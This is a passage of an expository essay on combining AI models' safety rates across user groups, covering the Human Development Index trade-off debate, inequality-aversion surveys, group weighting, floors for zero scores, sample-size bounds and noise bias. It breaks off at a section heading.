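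Anand's ethical objection is that a year of life should count equally everywhere, but the new index counts it for less where people are poor or have had little schooling. This objection has less force against group safety scores. In the HDI, a low income score means that an extra year of life for the same poor people adds less to the index. With groups of users, a low score for one group means that an extra point for the other groups, which the model already serves better, adds less to the combined score.

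### Replies to the criticism

Francisco Rodríguez, then head of research at the office that produces the HDI, defended the change in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa*. He argued that a country that has just suffered an HIV epidemic should care more about health than it did before, which the old average ruled out. He also denied that the 17,000-to-1 ratio implies anything about the value of life. The HDI is an index of capabilities, meaning people's opportunities to lead lives they have reason to value, and not a social welfare function. On this reading, the ratio mostly reflects how little extra income adds to capabilities in rich countries.

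Ravallion, in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, answers that a person who doesn't care about trade-offs has no reason to care about substitution, which is only about trade-offs. He adds that the weight on life expectancy itself fell in poor countries, so the declining value of income can't be the whole explanation. Ravallion's argument is stronger, because even if the HDI only describes capabilities, a government that tries to raise its score will follow the trade-offs in the formula, and so will developers who train a model to do well on a combined safety score.

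Ravallion agrees that perfect substitution was a flaw. His alternative, from the economist Satya Chakravarty, raises each score to a power between 0 and 1 before averaging. It ranks countries the same way as a CES function with an exponent between 0 and 1, so the dispute is partly about Cobb-Douglas's particular exponent and its behaviour near zero. Ravallion (2010) says in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* that such a function could have avoided most of the odd valuations while keeping substitution imperfect.

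In *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* (2017), the economist Eduardo Zambrano concludes that Chakravarty's indices have more sensible trade-offs than the HDI, but that the HDI produces more sensible rankings. He traces each fault to an axiom and shows how to build an index without those axioms.

The axioms behind the HDI explain much of the disagreement. Six of them lead to the 2010 formula, and the old average satisfies all but the requirement that a country at the subsistence level in any one dimension must score zero overall. That requirement is reasonable if the lower bound marks the point where life becomes impossible, but not if it is just the lowest income in the data.

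The change hardly affected the rankings. The rank correlation between the two versions is 0.9991, where 1 would mean an identical order. Kendall's rank correlation is 0.9784, which means that about 1% of country pairs swap places, or roughly 150 of the 14,000 pairs among 169 countries. Rodríguez similarly notes that sub-Saharan Africa's average was 62.3% of the world's under the new formula and would have been 64.1% under the old one.

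This is reassuring for readers who only want a ranking, but it doesn't answer Ravallion's objection to what the index rewards. It is also weak evidence about Models A and B, because most countries that do well in one dimension do well in the others, so any sensible rule puts them in much the same order. The rules produce different rankings in cases like a model that is safe for three groups and unsafe for a fourth.

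### What survives of the analogy

The marginal rate of substitution is useful here because it describes how much a gain for one group counts against a loss for another. Cobb-Douglas and CES functions let a tester choose this rate and state it plainly enough for a user to dispute. At p = 2 on harm rates, for example, one point of harm for Model A's fourth group counts as much as 30 points for another group. Ravallion asks the HDI's producers to be this open about their trade-offs. Openness matters more for safety scores because there are no market prices to check the rate against.

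The elasticity only describes how the rate at which one group's score trades off against another's changes with the scores. It can't show that groups of users are complements the way left and right shoes are. There is also no longer a special reason to prefer Cobb-Douglas. It is the right choice when testers can't compare one group's score with another's, but then they also have no grounds for saying that the model has failed one of the groups.

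## Who decides how heavily a failed group counts?

Welfare economists leave this decision to a social planner, which Rosenfeld and Xu describe as a real or fictitious entity that represents society's preferences. Safety testing has no such planner, so whoever designs the test decides, often without noticing. Their design sets both the exponent, which determines how much more a group counts because its score is low, and the group's weight, which determines how much it counts regardless of its score.

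It is easy to use extra weight in place of a low exponent, or the reverse. If a tester who worries about Model A's fourth group raises its weight from 25% to 40%, A's average falls from 0.918 to 0.874. With equal weights, an exponent of about −2.9 gives the same total. But suppose the next version of the model fails the first group instead of the fourth, with rates of 0.70, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.99. The total with the exponent is still 0.874, because a low exponent makes whichever group is doing worst count more. The reweighted average rises to 0.932, because the extra weight still goes to the fourth group.

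### Asking for a break-even rate

The most direct way to find someone's exponent, p, is to ask what single safety rate for all four groups they would consider as good as Model A's 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.70. Their answer is the equally distributed equivalent, and p is the value that makes A's total equal to it.

Suppose she says 0.88. With equal weights, p has to satisfy

0.75 × 0.99^p + 0.25 × 0.70^p = 0.88^p

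Algebra can't solve this for p, so the tester has to find it by trial and error. A's total is 0.885 at p = −2 and 0.873 at p = −3, reaching 0.880 at about −2.45. At that exponent, a point for the fourth group is worth 3.3 points for another group. The tester should tell her this, because she may disagree and change her answer. An answer of 0.90 would have given an exponent of −0.74, and 0.85 would have given about −4.9.

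Answers above 0.9175 don't fit because they imply an exponent above 1, which favours inequality. No exponent gives an answer below 0.70, which would mean accepting a lower rate for every group, including the fourth, to make the rates equal.

One answer also can't show whether she is thinking about safety rates or harm rates. A uniform safety rate of 0.88 is a uniform harm rate of 12%, which corresponds to p = 1.49 on harm rates. With that exponent, a point for the fourth group is worth 5.3 points for any other group. A second question can separate the two interpretations by asking what uniform safety rate she would accept in place of a version of Model A that is ten times safer, with rates of 0.999, 0.999, 0.999 and 0.97. The exponent on safety rates predicts 0.9915, and the exponent on harm rates predicts 0.988.

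### Borrowing the answer from surveys

Health economists have asked the public similar questions, because health services often have to choose between improving total health and helping the least healthy people. Robson, Harlass and Brück (2026), in *Health Inequality Aversion and Rank-Dependent Income Weights in the Netherlands*, told 1,101 Dutch adults about two groups with healthy life expectancies of 74 and 62 years. Programme A would add 7 years for the better-off group and 3 for the worse-off group. Programme B would add 3 years for the better-off group, while its gain for the worse-off group fell from 8 years to 2 over seven questions.

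A respondent's break-even answer is the point where she switches from B to A. The median respondent switched when B's gain for the worse-off group fell from 5 years to 4. The midpoint, 4.5 years, implies that she would accept a total gain of 7.5 years instead of 10 to have the gains shared more equally. That corresponds to an inequality aversion of 5.36 and makes a year for the worse-off group worth 2.6 years for the other group.

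Other surveys give very different values. In *Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England*, Robson, Asaria and colleagues (2016) developed the design that most later studies copied. Slejko, Ricci and colleagues (2025) adapted it for Americans in *Health Inequality Aversion in the United States*, as did Shimamoto, Doran and Cookson (2026) in *Public preferences for reducing health inequality in the US*. In *Specific egalitarianism?*, Costa-Font and Cowell (2025) instead used a direct trade-off and a choice between lotteries for an imaginary grandchild. The table shows each result converted into an exponent (one minus the aversion) and applied to Model A's safety rates. The values for Norway, Japan and Australia come from the Dutch study's review of earlier work.

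| Survey | Inequality aversion | Exponent p | Model A's total | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England, Costa-Font and Cowell (average) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.910 | A |
| Norway | 3.52 | −2.52 | 0.879 | B |
| Netherlands | 5.36 | −4.36 | 0.856 | B |
| US, Shimamoto and colleagues | 9.1 | −8.1 | 0.814 | B |
| England, Robson and colleagues | 10.95 | −9.95 | 0.797 | B |
| US, Slejko and colleagues | 12.12 | −11.12 | 0.789 | B |
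| Japan | 13.9 | −12.9 | 0.777 | B |
| Australia | 27.16 | −26.16 | 0.738 | B |

The two English surveys lead to different choices of model, so the way researchers ask the question can matter more than whom they ask. *How averse are the UK general public to inequalities in health*, a review of 15 British studies, found clear aversion in eight, none in two and mixed evidence in five. Estimates of aversion reached 28.9 when the groups differed in social position. The one study of unlabelled groups that estimated a range gave 5.76 to 7.63.

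People also disagree more than the medians show. Of the 440 Americans who gave Shimamoto and colleagues usable answers, 132 chose the programme that favoured the rich in all seven questions, and 154 chose the other programme all seven times. Only 35 gave the answer that matches the median. Hurley, Mentzakis and Walli-Attaei (2020) found a similar split in *Inequality aversion in income, health, and income-related health*, where nearly half of the participants showed very low aversion to health inequality and nearly half showed very high aversion.

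Inattention probably explains some of this polarisation. In the Dutch survey, 18.3% of the careless or confused respondents always chose the programme that favoured the better-off group, compared with 1.1% of the most careful. The shares who always favoured the worse-off group were 19.8% and 4.9%. But when Robson and colleagues removed poor answers, they kept only 472 of their 1,101 respondents, and those they dropped tended to be older, poorer and less educated. A model may well fail the same kinds of people, who would then have less say in how heavily the failure counts.

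Aversion to inequality also depends on what people are sharing. On average, participants in Hurley and colleagues' survey were more averse to unequal incomes than to unequal health. Costa-Font and Cowell put aversion at 0.8 to 1.5 for income and about 0.8 for health. Attitudes to unequal health may therefore be a poor guide to attitudes to unequal AI safety.

A survey that asked about the risk of harm would be a closer match. Suppose its respondents would accept a 25% higher average risk in exchange for everyone facing the same risk. Model B's harm rate of 10% is 21% higher than Model A's average of 8.25%, so they would seem to prefer B. But a tester couldn't just reuse the 25% figure, because it depends on how unequal the risks in the survey were. Someone with the same values would accept a larger increase in average risk to remove a large inequality than to remove a small one.

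The exponent also doesn't transfer directly, because the Dutch respondents compared life expectancies with a ratio of 1.19, while Model A's highest and lowest safety rates have a ratio of 1.41. At the Dutch exponent, a point for A's fourth group is worth 6.4 points for another group, but the median respondent valued a year for the worse-off group at only 2.6 years for the other. If we keep the 2.6 instead, the exponent is −1.74 on safety rates and 1.28 on harm rates. B still scores slightly better than A on both measures (0.900 against 0.889 on safety rates, and a harm rate of 10% against 10.5%).

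Even the 2.6 comes from respondents comparing years of healthy life, whereas unsafe responses range from mildly bad advice to encouragement of self-harm. Life expectancy covers a whole life, while a harm rate describes test prompts, which many users will never send. When someone asks for help with a crime, the victim may not be a user. People may also judge an inequality more harshly if a company could have prevented it. *Strengthening Methods and International Evidence on Health Inequality Aversion* (2026) reports that a workshop of researchers from 12 countries agreed that aversion may vary with the decision, that people's views are often incomplete or inconsistent, and that broad categories are more reliable than exact values. The surveys are good evidence that most people would give up some total benefit for equality, but they are poor evidence for any particular exponent.

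### Learning from past decisions

A third method infers the exponent from decision-makers' past choices. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, suggest using it to work out which welfare function American health officials had in mind when they closed schools and restaurants during the Covid-19 pandemic. The method requires data on how well each person or group fares under each option, plus either a welfare score for each option or a record of which option in each pair the decision-maker preferred. It then searches for the power mean that best fits those scores or preferences.

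For AI models, each record would contain the group scores of two candidate versions and the developer's choice of which to release. The number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups if the weights are known, but slightly faster than the number of groups if the method has to learn the weights too.

With enough data, the learned function is guaranteed to predict new choices of the same kind almost as well as the best power mean could. This doesn't show that the decision-maker used a power mean, or that any power mean they used was a good one. For four groups with known weights, the paper's formula requires about 2.4 million comparisons to guarantee, with 95% confidence, an error rate within ten percentage points of the best possible. That is a worst-case figure, and the method needed far less data in simulations, but no developer has made anywhere near that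 many release decisions.

The simulations used realistic scores from a food charity, where earlier researchers had modelled the preferences of 18 donors, volunteers, recipients and staff. Pardeshi and colleagues generated artificial choices from an exponent they had picked. The learned weights came closer to the true ones as the data grew and the noise fell. The exponent was harder to recover when it was negative, probably because changing a negative exponent alters fewer choices. A tester who wants to penalize failed groups strongly on safety rates needs a negative exponent.

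Asking new questions is much more efficient than using old records. If someone prefers Model B to Model A, her exponent on safety rates is below −0.74, and a well-chosen next pair can narrow the range further. *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation* (2020) uses similar comparisons to learn how someone trades a program's accuracy against its fairness to several groups, and finds that more groups require more questions.

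The bigger problem with past decisions is that they may have been made for reasons other than views on inequality. A developer may have released the model with less equal scores because it was cheaper to run or ready sooner, and this method would count that as tolerance of inequality. I would therefore rank it last of the three for safety scores. Break-even questions are better, as long as some of the people answering belong to groups the model might fail.

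### How much each group weighs

In this example, Model A's fourth group contains 1% of users and the other three contain 33% each. The table compares population and equal weights with inverse-size weights, which give smaller groups more weight.

| Weighting | Fourth group's weight | Model A's average | One user in the fourth group counts as much as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 1% | 0.987 | 1 other user |
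| Equal | 25% | 0.918 | 33 other users |
| Inverse size | 91.7% | 0.724 | 1,089 other users |

According to Monnier and colleagues, weighting groups by sample size limits the influence of small groups with noisy scores, while weighting them inversely to sample size draws attention to people who are less visible and more exposed to discrimination. They add that leaving out weights is also a choice.

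Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, object to weighting groups by size. They criticize a fairness test by Michael Kearns and colleagues that multiplies each group's distance from the overall score by its share of the population. A model passes if every product is below some tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.01, Model A passes when the fourth group has 1% of users, because 0.287 × 0.01 is about 0.003. At that tolerance, a group with less than 1% of the population could never make a model fail, even if every response it received was unsafe.

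This violates what Himmelreich and colleagues call "minimal justice," the principle that the standard should not be lower for disadvantaged groups. If testers measure a group's share by its share of the test cases, the test also discourages them from collecting data on a badly served minority, because adding those cases makes the model more likely to fail.

The objection is convincing against a test that certifies a model as fair to each group. It is weaker against population weights in a combined score for choosing between models, because those weights count every user equally. If the fourth group makes up 1% of users, Model A gives about 129 unsafe responses per 10,000 cases and Model B gives 1,000. Choosing B to protect the small group would be hard to justify to everyone else. Population weights are therefore a sensible default for ranking models, and the exponent can be used to give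 any priority to the worse off.

Population weights still require someone to choose the population. A group may be a small share of a chatbot's users because the chatbot serves it badly, and weighting by current users would then make that failure count less. Weighting by the number of people who could use the chatbot avoids this.

Some people also want to give a group extra weight because of who its members are. The Dutch survey measured this separately by asking every question twice, first about unnamed groups and then about the richest and poorest fifths of the population. Anyone whose answer changed was giving weight to income itself. About 52% gave the same answer both times, 31% favoured the poor more once the groups were named, and 18% favoured the rich more. A tester could also ask break-even questions twice, first with unnamed groups to find the exponent and then with named groups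 to find the weights.

### Splitting and merging groups

When groups have equal weights, the choice of groups determines how much each part of the user population counts. If a tester splits Model A's fourth group into two groups that both score 0.70, A's average falls from 0.918 to 0.874 and its geometric mean from 0.908 to 0.862. Both are now below Model B's 0.90, although no response has changed. Splitting one of the well-served groups instead raises A's average to 0.932, and merging all three into one lowers it to 0.845.

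Population weights prevent this because the two halves share the original group's weight, so the total changes only if the halves score differently. Suppose the fourth group's 0.70 is the average of 0.90 for one half and 0.50 for the other. With each half at a weight of 12.5%, A's average stays at 0.918, but its geometric mean falls from 0.908 to 0.898, just below B's. This fall is legitimate because the tester has learned that some users are much worse off than the group's score suggested.

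*Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud, 2025) proposes a way to set weights when population figures are missing or inappropriate. Similar items, or "clones", share their weight, so adding near-copies of a benchmark task doesn't increase its influence. *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (2026) discusses weights that are always positive, respect symmetry, change smoothly and are affected only by new items nearby. If such weights were applied to user groups, A's average would stay at about 0.918 after the fourth group split into two nearly identical halves.

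Someone still has to define similarity. If the tester treated groups with similar scores as clones, A's first three groups would share one weight and its average would fall to 0.845. Similarity should therefore depend on users' characteristics, not their scores. People can disagree about those characteristics too, such as whether speakers of two closely related languages form one group or two.

### Who may draw the lines?

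Scoring users by one characteristic at a time can hide a failure. Suppose a model has a safety rate of 0.99 for young men and older women but 0.80 for young women and older men, and all four groups are the same size. Men, women, younger users and older users then all score 0.895, so separate tests by sex and by age would find no difference.

Combining characteristics reveals the failure but increases the number of groups. Himmelreich and colleagues count 2,592 groups from three yes-or-no characteristics, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities, without including age. At 1,000 cases per group, a tester would need about 2.6 million cases, and smaller samples make the scores noisy. The choice of function also matters more when there are more groups. In simulations by Monnier and colleagues, the rank correlations between different fairness rules were 0.73 to 0.87 with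 four groups but 0.49 to 0.79 with eight.

Monnier and colleagues assume that society has already decided which characteristics are sensitive. Lists of legally protected characteristics are a reasonable start, but they can miss a group that the model fails. In the eating-disorder test by Wang, Chu and colleagues, for example, body mass index mattered far more than gender or race.

A developer that defines the groups after seeing the results can improve its score by merging a failed group with a well-served one. For example, averaging Model A's fourth group with one of the others leaves three equally weighted groups and raises the average to 0.942. A critic can lower the score by splitting the failed group. Both should therefore have to commit to the groups and weights before anyone runs the test. If users or outside researchers later find a group missing from the list, the tester can publish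 that group's score separately and add the group to the next round, with weights that again add up to 1.

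## What happens when a group's score is zero or rests on few test cases?

Suppose one model has safety rates of 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0, and another has 0.99, 0, 0 and 0. Their averages are 0.74 and 0.25. With any exponent of zero or below, both get a total of exactly 0, and so does a model that is unsafe in every case for everyone. A tester therefore can't use the total to choose between them. The total also stays at 0 if a developer fixes the second model for two of its three failed groups.

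The usual fix is to replace any zero with a small positive number, called a floor, before the calculation. With a floor of 0.001, Cobb-Douglas gives the first model 0.176 and the second 0.006, which ranks them correctly. But the size of the total depends heavily on the floor. Each group that scores zero multiplies the Cobb-Douglas total by the floor raised to the power of that group's weight, so a floor ten times as high multiplies the first model's total by 10^0.25, or 1.78.

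| Floor | First model, Cobb-Douglas | First model, harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.314 | 0.039 |
| 0.001 | 0.176 | 0.004 |
| 0.000001 | 0.031 | 0.000004 |

Under Cobb-Douglas, a third model with 0.20 for all four groups would rank below the first model with a floor of 0.01 and above it with a floor of 0.001. Under the harmonic mean, the first model's total is about four times the floor, almost regardless of its scores for the other three groups.

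Combining harm rates with an exponent above 1 requires no floor, because a failed group has a harm rate of 1, which the formula can use without adjustment. At p = 2, total harm is 50% for the model with one failed group and 87% for the model with three.

### A floor in a measure of general ability

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) shows the effect of a floor, although it applies the power mean to abilities instead of user groups. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues had scored two OpenAI models from 0 to 100% in ten domains, including mathematics, reasoning and visual processing. GPT-5, a 2025 model, averaged 58%, and the older GPT-4 averaged 27%. GPT-5 scored 100% in mathematics and in reading and writing, but 0 in long-term memory storage.

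Fourati objects that a system without lasting memory isn't general, however good it is at mathematics. The study calculates the total for every exponent from −1 to 1 and averages the results, instead of choosing one exponent. It uses a floor of one in a million.

| Model | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | Whole range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
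| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

GPT-5's score of 16% under the geometric mean depends heavily on the floor that replaces its zero in memory storage. Memory storage is one of ten equally weighted domains, so it multiplies the total by the floor to the power 0.1. That factor is 0.25 for Fourati's floor of one in a million and 0.50 for a floor of one in a thousand, so the higher floor would about double GPT-5's total, to 31%. A floor of one in a billion would halve it to 8%. The floor also affects the comparison between models, because GPT-4 has zeros in four domains. GPT-5's geometric mean is nearly 70 times as high as GPT-4's with Fourati's floor, but only 8.5 times as high with a floor of one in a thousand.

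The result also depends on the units. GPT-5's 16% fits scores written as fractions of 1, but the main text defines scores on a scale from 0 to 100. On that scale, a floor of 0.000001 is a hundred times smaller relative to the scores, and GPT-5 would get about 10%.

Fourati also simulates a successor to GPT-5 whose memory storage improves from 0 to 30% while everything else stays the same. The average would rise only from 58% to 61%, while the geometric mean would rise from 16% to 55%. Fourati takes this large rise as a sign that modest progress on the weakest ability raises the overall score disproportionately. But most of the rise comes from moving memory storage off the floor. The first percentage point adds about 24 points to the geometric mean, and the next 29 together add about 16.

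Fourati's appendix shows the same thing within a single domain. GPT-5's reasoning score of 70% combines five skills, one of which, adapting to new rules, has a score of 0. The geometric mean is 19% with that skill at its official weight of 10%, and 5% with all five skills weighted equally. With a floor of one in a thousand, those figures would be 38% and 22%.

The whole-range score depends much less on the floor. It would be 29% instead of 24% with a floor of one in a thousand, and it settles at about 22% as the floor shrinks towards zero. GPT-5's score averages about 46% over the positive exponents, where the floor has only a slight effect, and about 1% over the negative exponents. Averaging over exponents is therefore a reasonable way to limit the floor's influence, although the tester still has to choose the range. A range from −3 to 1 would roughly halve GPT-5's whole-range score.

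Fourati supports the whole-range score by comparing it with results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which two versions of GPT-5 scored 18% and 10%. GPT-5's whole-range score of 24% is closer to these results than its average of 58% is. This is weak evidence, because a percentage of puzzles solved and a percentage of human ability are different quantities. Fourati's other example doesn't need the floor, because none of the four models scored zero on any of the 17 benchmarks it combines. The best of them, Gemini 3 Pro, scores 67% over the whole range, compared with an average of 72%.

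### Floors in published indices

In *The Token Efficiency Index*, Wong, Das and Dhami (2026) use a floor of one in a billion. They score how efficiently 39 organisations use the AI services they pay for, on three measures such as the share of use that goes to expensive models. They rescale each measure so that the best organisation gets 1 and the worst gets 0, so every measure has at least one zero. Their headline score uses a different method, and they calculate the geometric mean only to check how much the choice of formula matters.

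The floor, a programming constant, determines how much a last place lowers an organisation's score. An organisation that came first on two measures and last on the third would get the cube root of one in a billion, or 0.001, with Wong and colleagues' floor and 0.01 with Fourati's. Its average would be 0.67. Wong and colleagues say that the floor has a negligible effect on other scores, but this is true only for organisations without a zero.

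The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has a better argument for its floor. Its Gender Inequality Index combines women's reproductive health, political and educational standing, and participation in the labour market. It uses geometric means across these dimensions and a harmonic mean across the sexes, so it could not be calculated for a country with no women in parliament. UNDP's *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the index's launch in 2010, reports that 2 of 138 countries had none and that UNDP replaced the zero with 0.1%, on the grounds that women without seats in parliament still have some political influence. UNDP (2015) reports the same replacement for 4 of 155 countries.

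According to both documents, these countries' ranks are sensitive to the replacement value. The lowest share above zero in 2010 was 0.7%, so UNDP could also have justified using that figure. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) keep the 0.1% minimum and use the share of seats to the power of one sixth in the women's score. Replacing zero with 0.7% instead of 0.1% would therefore increase that score by 38%.

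For its inequality-adjusted development index, UNDP instead adds one year of schooling to everyone's total before measuring inequality. This removes the zeros without treating them differently from other low values, but it changes every result. For two people with 4 and 9 years of schooling, Atkinson's index with an inequality aversion of 1 falls from 7.7% to 5.7%.

For safety rates, the floor can be based on the number of test cases. If a model behaves safely in none of a group's n cases, its true rate for that group could plausibly be as high as about 3/n, because at that rate it would still fail every case about 5% of the time. For 1,000 cases, that limit is 0.003. Fourati suggests reading the floor as a "minimal detectable competence", but detecting a rate of one in a million would take about three million cases, so a test with 1,000 cases can't justify a floor that low.

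### When a zero is bad luck

If a group's true safety rate is 0.10, there is a 12% chance (0.9^20) that 20 tests produce no safe responses. If the other three groups score 0.99, the true Cobb-Douglas total is 0.56. The measured total is also 0.56 with two safe responses, but it falls to 0.47 with one and to 0 with none. A single response can therefore change the total by 0.47, but it changes the average by only 0.0125.

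Cousins uses this kind of accident to work out how many cases a Cobb-Douglas total needs. If two groups have equal weight, and the model is always safe for one and has an unknown safety rate s for the other, the total is the square root of s. The tester wants the estimate to be within e of the true total with probability at least 1 − d.

If s is 0, she will see no safe cases and has to report a total of e or less. If the true total is above 2e, she has to report more than e. But she may see no safe cases then too, and she can't give both answers to the same data. Her sample must therefore be large enough that a group whose rate puts the total above 2e would show no safe case with a probability of at most d. A total above 2e means that s is above 4e², so she needs at least about

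ln(1/d) / (4e²)

cases. For e = 0.05 and d = 0.05, that is 3.0/0.01, or about 300. Telling a safety rate of 0 from a rate of 0.10 takes only 29 cases. The product needs ten times as many because a total of 0.10 corresponds to a safety rate of only 0.01.

Lowering the weak group's weight makes this much worse. With a weight of w, the total is s^w, so evaluators have to distinguish a rate of (2e)^(1/w) from zero.

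| Weight of the weak group | Safety rate that gives a total of 0.10 | Cases needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 300 |
| 0.25 | 0.0001 | 30,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.0000000001 | 30 billion |

As the weight approaches zero, the number of test cases required grows without limit. Nobody should run a test with 30 billion cases. In practice, a model that is safe once in ten billion cases is no better than one that is never safe, even if the function gives the first a score of 0.10 and the second a score of 0.

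The harmonic mean is stricter than Cobb-Douglas but easier to estimate near zero. With a weight of 0.1 on the weak group, a total of 0.10 corresponds to a safety rate of 0.011, and the same argument gives a minimum of about 270 cases. A floor of one in a million also helps Cobb-Douglas, but not enough, because the minimum is still about 105,000 cases.

These problems mostly disappear when the scores are well above zero. With 100 cases, the standard error of a rate of 0.70 is 4.6 points. An error of that size in Model A's fourth group moves the average by 1.1 points and the Cobb-Douglas total by 1.5.

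For harm rates with an exponent of 1 or more, Cousins proves an ordinary bound. With m cases for each of g groups, the error in the total is at most

√(ln(2g/d) / (2m))

with a probability of at least 1 − d. For four groups, about 1,000 cases each are enough to get within five points 95% of the time. This holds for every exponent from 1 upwards, for any weights and for any true harm rates. It also grows slowly with the number of groups, reaching about 2,300 cases per group for 2,592 groups. The bound exists because, at these exponents, errors of up to five points in the groups' harm rates can never change the total by more than five points. Below 1 there is no such guarantee.

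At least 300 cases are needed and even that may not be enough, but 1,000 is always enough. Five points is also a poor margin for models that harm users in 1% of cases, and by the formula, getting within one point takes about 25,000 cases per group. Cousins gives another bound that uses the variance of the results, which lowers this to about 1,300 if no group's harm rate is above 1%.

### Noise makes equal groups look unequal

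Small samples also bias some measures in a predictable direction. Model B is equally safe for all four groups, but in a test with 20 cases per group, some groups will score higher than others by chance. Over many tests, these errors cancel out in the average score. The worst-group score tends to be too low because it always comes from the unluckiest group, and the largest gap tends to be too high because it compares the luckiest group with the unluckiest.

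| Cases per group | Model B's average | Typical worst-group score | Typical largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.02 |

Model A's worst-group score stays close to 0.70 even with 20 cases, because its fourth group is so far behind that luck rarely changes which group is last. Noise therefore lowers the worst-group score more for the equal model, B, than for A, and B's true lead of 20 points shrinks to about 13.

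Small samples distort the total much less when the exponent is moderate. A low exponent gives more weight to groups that score low by chance than to groups that score high by chance, but with 20 cases per group this lowers Model B's Cobb-Douglas total by only about 0.2 of a point and its harmonic mean by about 0.4. Harm rates are more sensitive. At p = 2, Model B's total harm averages between 11% and 12% instead of 10%.

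Lum and colleagues examined six measures of differences between groups, including the largest gap, the ratio of the highest score to the lowest, and the variance, and found that all six were too high on average. When they divided about 5,000 people evenly into 5 to 150 groups in simulations, the error grew with the number of groups. A tester who compares 40 languages and 15 age bands could therefore conclude that a model is less fair across languages than across age bands, even if the true differences are the same.

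The error in the variance can be calculated exactly. On average, the measured variance equals the true variance plus the average squared standard error of the groups' scores, so the correction subtracts that average. A group with rate s and n cases has a squared standard error of s(1 − s)/n. With 100 groups of 50 cases each and a true rate of 0.80 for every group, the average is 0.0032. Without the correction, the groups' rates would seem to have a standard deviation of about 5.7 percentage points, even though they are identical.

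The bootstrap, a common way to estimate a margin of error, repeatedly draws new samples from the test results and recalculates the measure. This resampling adds more chance variation to what is already in the data. In simulations by Lum and colleagues, when all groups were equal, 95% intervals for the uncorrected and single-corrected variance never contained the true value. Intervals for a "double-corrected" variance, which subtracts both sources of noise, contained it in 93% to 99.7% of simulations.

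They then tested a program that predicts people's incomes from census data. With the uncorrected variance, the program appeared clearly better at recognising high earners in some racial and age groups than in others. With the double correction, the data were compatible with no difference. That doesn't prove the program treated the groups equally, because some were too small to tell. The oldest age band, for example, made up 0.1% of the test data.

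A tester can use the corrected variance to adjust a power mean with a moderate exponent, because the penalty for unequal scores is roughly proportional to their variance. The worst-group score has no equally simple correction. The variance correction also fails where it matters most, for a group with no safe cases. Its s(1 − s)/n is zero, so the formula treats the group's score as perfectly certain, even though this kind of result is the least certain.

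### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to leave out groups with too few cases. Lum and colleagues warn that this can exclude marginalised people from the analysis. Without its fourth group, Model A would score 0.99 at every exponent.

Collecting more cases is better, and AI testers can often do this more easily than researchers who work with census data. A group with few users can still have a thousand test prompts. The main costs are translation, checking and human grading, and a thousand rewordings of 20 questions give less information than a thousand different questions. Estimating a safety rate of 0.70 to within five percentage points takes about 320 independent cases.

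Testers can also publish an interval for each group. The total never falls when a group's score rises, so putting the lower ends of all the intervals into the formula gives a lower limit for the total, and putting in the upper ends gives an upper limit. If a group has no safe cases out of 20, its true rate could be as high as 0.14. With the other three groups at 0.99, the Cobb-Douglas total could range from 0 to 0.61, but the average only from 0.74 to 0.78. Even with no safe cases out of 1,000, the Cobb-Douglas total could be as high as 0.23.

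Many comparisons are inconclusive when the intervals accurately reflect uncertainty. At p = 2 on harm rates, Model B leads Model A by five points. The margin of error on that lead is also about five points with 100 cases per group, but less than two with 1,000.

Himmelreich and colleagues build on Lum and colleagues' work by scoring a model on one end of the groups' intervals. Their "optimist's" measure is the lowest upper end of any group's interval, and their "pessimist's" measure is the lowest lower end. With 20 cases in Model A's fourth group, these are 0.87 and 0.53; with 1,000 cases, they are 0.72 and 0.68. A developer who wants a good optimist's score therefore has a reason to test the fourth group as little as possible, while one who wants a good pessimist's score has a reason to test it more. When Himmelreich and colleagues trained and scored programs on growing shares of standard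 data sets, both measures tended to rise, probably because the programs also improved with more data. Adding cases to a safety test doesn't improve the model, so the optimist's measure is the riskier choice.

Both measures use s(1 − s)/n to set the width of the interval, so they share the flaw of the variance correction. If a model is safe in all 20 of a group's cases, the lower end of its interval is 1.00, although its true rate could easily be 0.90. An exact interval for proportions has a lower end of 0.86 in this case. The intervals also have to be wider when there are many groups, because some will miss the true rate by chance.

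Shrinkage pulls each group's estimate towards the overall mean, more strongly for groups with fewer cases. If a tester counts the mean as 20 extra cases, and Model A has 20 cases per group with results that match its true rates, the fourth group's estimate rises from 0.70 to 0.81 and the other three fall from 0.99 to 0.95. This reduces accidental extremes, and no group gets a zero unless the overall mean is zero. But it also hides real failures. The harmonic mean of A's shrunken scores is 0.913, which puts A ahead of Model B, although B is ahead on the true rates. With 1,000 cases per group, the fourth group's estimate would be 0.704, so shrinkage hides a failure mainly when the tester has little data on the group. Shrinkage is therefore a poor default for a score meant to expose failed groups.

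A milder version adds one imaginary safe case and one imaginary unsafe case to every group. A group with no safe cases out of 20 gets 1/22, or 0.045, and one with none out of 1,000 gets about 0.001. This sets a minimum score that falls as the evidence for a true zero grows, and it barely changes the scores of well-tested groups.

If a tester still needs a fixed floor, she can publish the totals for several floors side by side. The model with one failed group would get 0.31, 0.18 and 0.03 for the three floors in the first table, and readers would see that its ranking against the model with 0.20 for everyone depends on an arbitrary choice of floor. They would have no way to know which total is right, so the tester should also name the groups that scored zero and say how many test cases each had.

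## What does the choice of function change in practice, and when is a minimum for each group better?

Few real models differ as neatly as Models A and B, so only data can show how often the choice of rule changes a ranking.

### How often rankings change

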